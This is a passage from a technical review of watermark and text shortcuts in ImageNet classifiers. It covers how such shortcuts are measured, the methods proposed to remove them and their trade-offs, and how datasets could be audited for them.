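The AUC can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Each watermarked picture in the study is a copy of a clean one, but the AUC doesn't take this pairing into account. Suppose the watermark in the worked example raised the activations from 0.2 to 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.9 to 1.1. The AUC would be only 0.78, even though every activation rose, because the clean pictures differ so much that some still have higher activations than watermarked copies of others.

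For activations that follow a bell curve, a shift of s standard deviations on every picture gives

AUC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A shift of half a standard deviation gives an AUC of about 0.64, which looks weak. But if the "apron" logit has a standard deviation of 2 across clean pictures, half of that is 1, and adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds of "apron" against every other class by about 2.7. That is enough to change close decisions. Bykov and colleagues had the matched pairs they needed to avoid this problem. For each class, they could have reported the average change in the logit from a clean picture to its copy, and the number of copies on which the class became the network's answer.

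Reliance on text also depends on the model. DINOv2's neurons may well respond to text, but the misleading class names that Zaigrajew and colleagues used did not reduce the accuracy of the classifier built on DINOv2.

### The missing counts of watermarked photographs

Before calling the "broom" response a spurious correlation, one would want to know that watermarks are more common in ImageNet's broom photographs than in its other pictures. *Mark My Words* shows examples of watermarked training photographs but gives no counts by class. Chormai and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that a number of ImageNet classes have Chinese watermarks in their training photographs, but they give no figures either. They add that carton photographs often have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom right corner, so Latin letters and digits could also be weak signs of a carton.

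The count for a single class doesn't show how well a watermark predicts that class, because this also depends on how often the watermark appears in other classes. Of the Granny Smith photographs, 53 have the iStockphoto watermark. If each of the other 999 classes had one picture with it, 53 of the 1,052 pictures with this watermark, or 5%, would be Granny Smiths. That is 50 times the 0.1% expected for a picture chosen at random, so a classifier would gain from using the watermark. If each of the other classes also had 53, the watermark would carry no information about the class.

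The two pictures that Bykov and colleagues removed from their baseline allow a very rough estimate of how many ImageNet training photographs have Chinese watermarks. If 2 in 1,000 is typical, about 2,600 of the 1.3 million do. The real number could easily be several times lower or higher, and it would not show which classes the photographs are in. The best evidence linking "broom" and "safe" to watermarks is still the four watermarked photographs that activated both logits in the DORA study.

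### What ImageNet-W adds

ImageNet-W measures answers and probabilities, so it partly tests whether the responses of classes other than "carton" matter. They may matter, because in Li and colleagues' results, switches to "carton" probably explain only part of ResNet-50's loss of accuracy.

The difference between texts also suggests that the watermark makes networks predict other classes more often. On ResNet-50, the main ImageNet-W text lowers accuracy more than four times as much as the Chinese numerals, although both have six characters in the same size and position. But denser characters also hide more of the picture, and the iStockphoto test shows that a watermark can make a network misclassify many images without assigning many of them to the class that learned the watermark.

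Counting how often models wrongly predict each class on ImageNet-W would help to separate the effect of other shortcuts from damage to the picture. If the text mainly hides objects, the errors should be spread over similar classes, as when a model mistakes one breed of dog for another. If the other shortcuts matter, models should wrongly predict "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" far more often than they do when a plain grey strip covers the same pixels.

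## Can the shortcut be removed, and how should datasets be audited?

Engineers can greatly weaken a watermark shortcut once they know about it. They can drop the features that respond to text, train the network with the watermark on pictures of many classes, or subtract the watermark's effect from the network's activations. Retraining the network on new pictures is not enough, because its text detectors can survive. Weakening one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another, so an audit has to look for several shortcuts and compare predictions before and after a fix.

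### Why retraining is not enough

Bykov and colleagues retrained DenseNet121, one of the networks in which DORA had found text detectors, on the CheXpert chest X-rays. Although the training could change every weight in the network, neuron 427, which detects Latin letters, had an AUC of 0.81 afterwards, compared with 0.84 before. The result was similar for neuron 768, which detects Chinese characters, and DORA still flagged both as outliers.

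Training changes a weight only if the change helps with the new task. Chest X-rays presumably contain few Chinese characters, so little in the training would push neuron 768 to stop responding to them. Latin letters are more worrying, because X-rays often have letters marking the left or right side, and a letter detector might help with the new task. Bykov and colleagues did not test whether text changed the diagnoses, so the result shows only that the detectors remained after training.

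### Dropping the sensitive features

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues propose a simple remedy for engineers who keep a feature extractor fixed and train only a new last layer. They ranked the roughly 2,200 features of DenseNet-161 by d, their measure of how well a feature separates pictures watermarked with Chinese text from clean ones. They then dropped the most sensitive features and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object. They ran ten versions with the same training settings, dropping 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 50% of the features.

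Dropping 0.5% of the features, or about 11, sharply reduced the new logits' response to Chinese text. Dropping up to 10%, or about 220, did not significantly affect accuracy. The AUCs of the 256 classes also became less spread out, so fewer classes responded strongly in either direction.

The method works because each new logit is a weighted sum of the features, so dropping a feature removes its share of the text's effect. But many weak responses among the remaining features can add up to a strong one. Suppose text shifts each of 100 independent features by 0.2 standard deviations. Each feature alone has an AUC of only 0.56, but their sum shifts by 2 standard deviations and has an AUC of 0.92. Training a last layer on Caltech-256 is unlikely to combine the features this way if text there is unrelated to the labels. Training on ImageNet could, because any remaining text features would still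 help classify the carton photographs.

The remedy also requires the engineer to know which artifact to look for, because a ranking based on Chinese text may miss a feature that responds to the iStockphoto logo. Bykov and colleagues tested one network and one target dataset, and did not compare their method with dropping the same number of features at random. They did not report the new classifiers' predictions on watermarked pictures, so it is unclear how many mistakes the remedy prevents.

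### Adding the watermark to other classes

The most obvious fix is to delete the watermarked photographs and retrain, but this also discards good pictures of cartons. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) instead added the watermark to pictures of other classes, a method they call Class Artifact Compensation. If the watermark is equally common in every class, it no longer helps to predict the label, and further training should make the network rely on it less.

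They copied each artifact from an affected photograph and blended it into other pictures. Each new pixel was ax + (1 − a)z, where x is the original pixel, z is the artifact's pixel and a is the original pixel's share of the blend. They then trained VGG-16 for ten more passes through a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, and gave a comparison network the same extra training without the added artifacts.

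When Anders and colleagues put the artifact on every validation picture, the treated network did clearly better than the comparison network for the carton class's Chinese text and the jigsaw pattern. It did no better for the Alibaba watermark, and at best slightly better for the garbage-truck watermark. Accuracy on the original pictures did not visibly fall. The Alibaba watermark had little effect on either network, so that result may not mean the method failed. The watermark is small and sits in a corner that training often crops out.

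A second version needs no further training of the network. Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell activations with the artifact from activations without it. The classifier gives a direction v, of length 1, that points from clean to affected pictures. They then replaced each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v + (v·z)v

where z is now the average activation vector of clean pictures. For example, if v is (1, 0), h is (5, 2) and z is (1, 3), then h′ is (1, 2). The correction sets the part of h along v to its usual value on clean pictures and leaves the rest alone.

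The correction works only if v represents the artifact and nothing else. In the stole class, all the pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues applied the correction in a late layer, the stole became less important in the heatmaps and the corners became more important. The correction had removed part of the object because the stole and the artifact always appeared together in the examples.

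### Good detection does not guarantee good removal

In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared 16 ways of finding such a direction. They removed the part of h along v entirely, replacing h with h − (v·h)v. To find each direction, they used 500 pairs of pictures with and without a watermark. They measured how much of the lost accuracy the correction failed to recover:

unrecovered share = (clean accuracy − corrected accuracy) / (clean accuracy − watermarked accuracy)

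Here "corrected accuracy" is the accuracy on watermarked pictures after the correction. A share of 0 means accuracy recovered fully, and a share above 1 means the correction lowered it further. If a watermark lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% and the correction raises it to 88%, the share is 0.7.

The table shows results for SigLIP with the word "husky" on pictures of cats and "church" on pictures of goldfish. The F1 score measures how well the direction detects the watermark, and 1 is perfect.

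| Way of finding the direction | Husky on cat: F1 | Unrecovered share | Church on goldfish: F1 | Unrecovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Difference of medians | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| LAT (main direction of the differences within pairs) | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
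| PCA (main direction of variation among all pictures) | 0.46 | 3.6 | 0.20 | 2.6 |

The support vector machine detects "church" almost perfectly but recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, while LAT is a poor detector but recovers 85% or more of it in both cases. Pahde and colleagues published PatCAV in 2025 as a method for finding the direction in which a concept changes the activations. It gives the same results as the difference of means.

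A likely reason is that a classifier favors features that separate the two groups cleanly. Suppose a watermark raises two features by 1 each, but the second varies ten times as much among ordinary pictures. The classifier will rely almost entirely on the first, so removing the classifier's direction leaves most of the change in the second, whereas the difference of means includes both changes. The same problem could affect the ranking in *Mark My Words*, because a feature with a modest d can still change the logits a lot.

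### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Li and colleagues named their paper on this problem after Whac-A-Mole, an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to each image. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary network lost 15.4 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading. One method balanced the training data using labels for the second object but not for the background. It removed the loss from misleading objects, but the loss from misleading backgrounds grew to 60.2 points.

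They also retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different edits to the training pictures. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and changes in percentage points. The texture column is for pictures repainted in another style, and the background column is for pictures with a background from another class.

| Training of the last layer | Clean accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Texture | Background |
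|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermarks added | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Textures changed | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Backgrounds changed | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that changing textures or backgrounds strengthens the watermark shortcut. Their ImageNet evidence is weak, because the rise in the Carton Gap from 30 to 36 points amounts to only three of the 50 carton photographs, and the IN-W Gap barely changes. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence of the general problem.

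Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and one for unedited pictures. Another small classifier estimates the probability P(d | x) that picture x has edit d, and the final logit for each class is

logit(x) = Σ P(d | x) × logit from the last layer for edit d

so a picture that seems to have a watermark gets its answer mostly from the layer trained on watermarks. The weighting matters, since a plain average of the layers had a Carton Gap of +36. With a stronger feature extractor, an MAE transformer, the ensemble cut the Carton Gap from 24 to 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. But the engineer must know the kinds of shortcut in advance. For watermarks alone, simply adding them in training worked about as well.

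In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi explains the trade-off with a simple model in which each cue adds or subtracts its log-odds. A background that matches the label 95% of the time counts for ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, and a watermark that matches 90% of the time counts for 2.2. Suppose the bird itself counts for 2.4. If only the background is misleading, the total is 2.4 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.7, and the network answers correctly, partly because the watermark offsets the background. If training removes the watermark cue, the total falls to −0.5 and the network answers incorrectly. When both cues mislead, removing the watermark cue raises the total from −2.7 to −0.5, and removing both raises it to 2.4.

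Alavi's experiment with birds, backgrounds and stock-photo watermarks fits this pattern. Training with edited watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Training with edited backgrounds lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. But accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 85.8% with edited watermarks, to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, and to 98.2% with both edits. A partial fix can therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy on some pictures.

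These edits were exact because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With edits from an image generator, accuracy on the worst group reached only 78.9%. Across three datasets, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the background type. Bad edits can also do harm. When 5% of the background edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

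Methods that do not need a list of edits are less dependable. Alavi also tested ShortcutProbe, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025. It raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5% but did not improve it on two versions of Spawrious, a benchmark with misleading locations.

### A search of all 1,000 classes

All these fixes depend on finding the shortcut. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched every ImageNet class for shortcuts, using about 13 hours of human labelling. For each class, they multiplied each feature just below the logits by its weight for that class to get the feature's contribution to the logit. They then used principal component analysis to find contributions that vary together across the class's training pictures. In the hummingbird class, one component responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the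 class's training pictures.

Starting from a plain grey image, they synthesised a picture for each of the 128 components with the most variation, and kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then compared each synthesised picture with the five training pictures in which the component was strongest, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, they had 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

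Neuhaus and colleagues tested these features on real photographs that showed the feature but not the object. Classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. This is stronger evidence than a high AUC for a neuron, because it shows that the feature alone can produce the wrong label. The team collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features, but kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled it, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often these mistakes happen.

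They also proposed a correction called SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the logit whenever that contribution is positive. They used an average AUC to measure how well the class's predicted probability separates real examples from the misleading photographs. SpuFix improved this separation but left much of the problem in place. For the network used in the search, it raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. For ConvNeXt-L, a stronger network, it raised the AUC only from 0.803 to 0.819.

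### What an audit should include

A full audit would search the model for unusual neurons, probe them with synthetic artifacts, trace them to training pictures, count the affected pictures in each class, and compare predictions with and without the artifact. In the DORA paper and *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues searched three ImageNet networks and one CLIP network, probed 20 ImageNet networks, and found examples of watermarked training photographs. They did not count the photographs by class or measure changes in predictions. Li and colleagues measured such changes, and Boreiko and colleagues counted the watermarks in one class, "Granny Smith".

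Counting watermarked pictures is slow, but an auditor can count them in a sample. If 7% of a class's pictures have a watermark, as in "Granny Smith", a random sample of 50 has about a 3% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of catching a watermark that appears on 1% of a class's pictures, an auditor needs about 300 pictures from each class, or 300,000 for all of ImageNet. Sorting the pictures by the activation of a neuron known to detect text would be much faster, but it would miss any watermark that the neuron does not respond to. A small random sample could show how many it misses.

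When comparing predictions, the auditor should use matched pictures and report which classes the network predicts more or less often. After a fix, the auditor should repeat the comparison with a watermark that the fix did not use, since the network may have learned to ignore only one particular text. The auditor should also test backgrounds and other known shortcuts, in case the fix has made the network rely on them more.

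The search for shortcuts may need repeating too. Alavi also built a system that looks for them by comparing captions of pictures that are difficult for the model with captions of those it classifies confidently and correctly. In one run on the bird pictures, the system found the watermark only after training had addressed the background shortcut.
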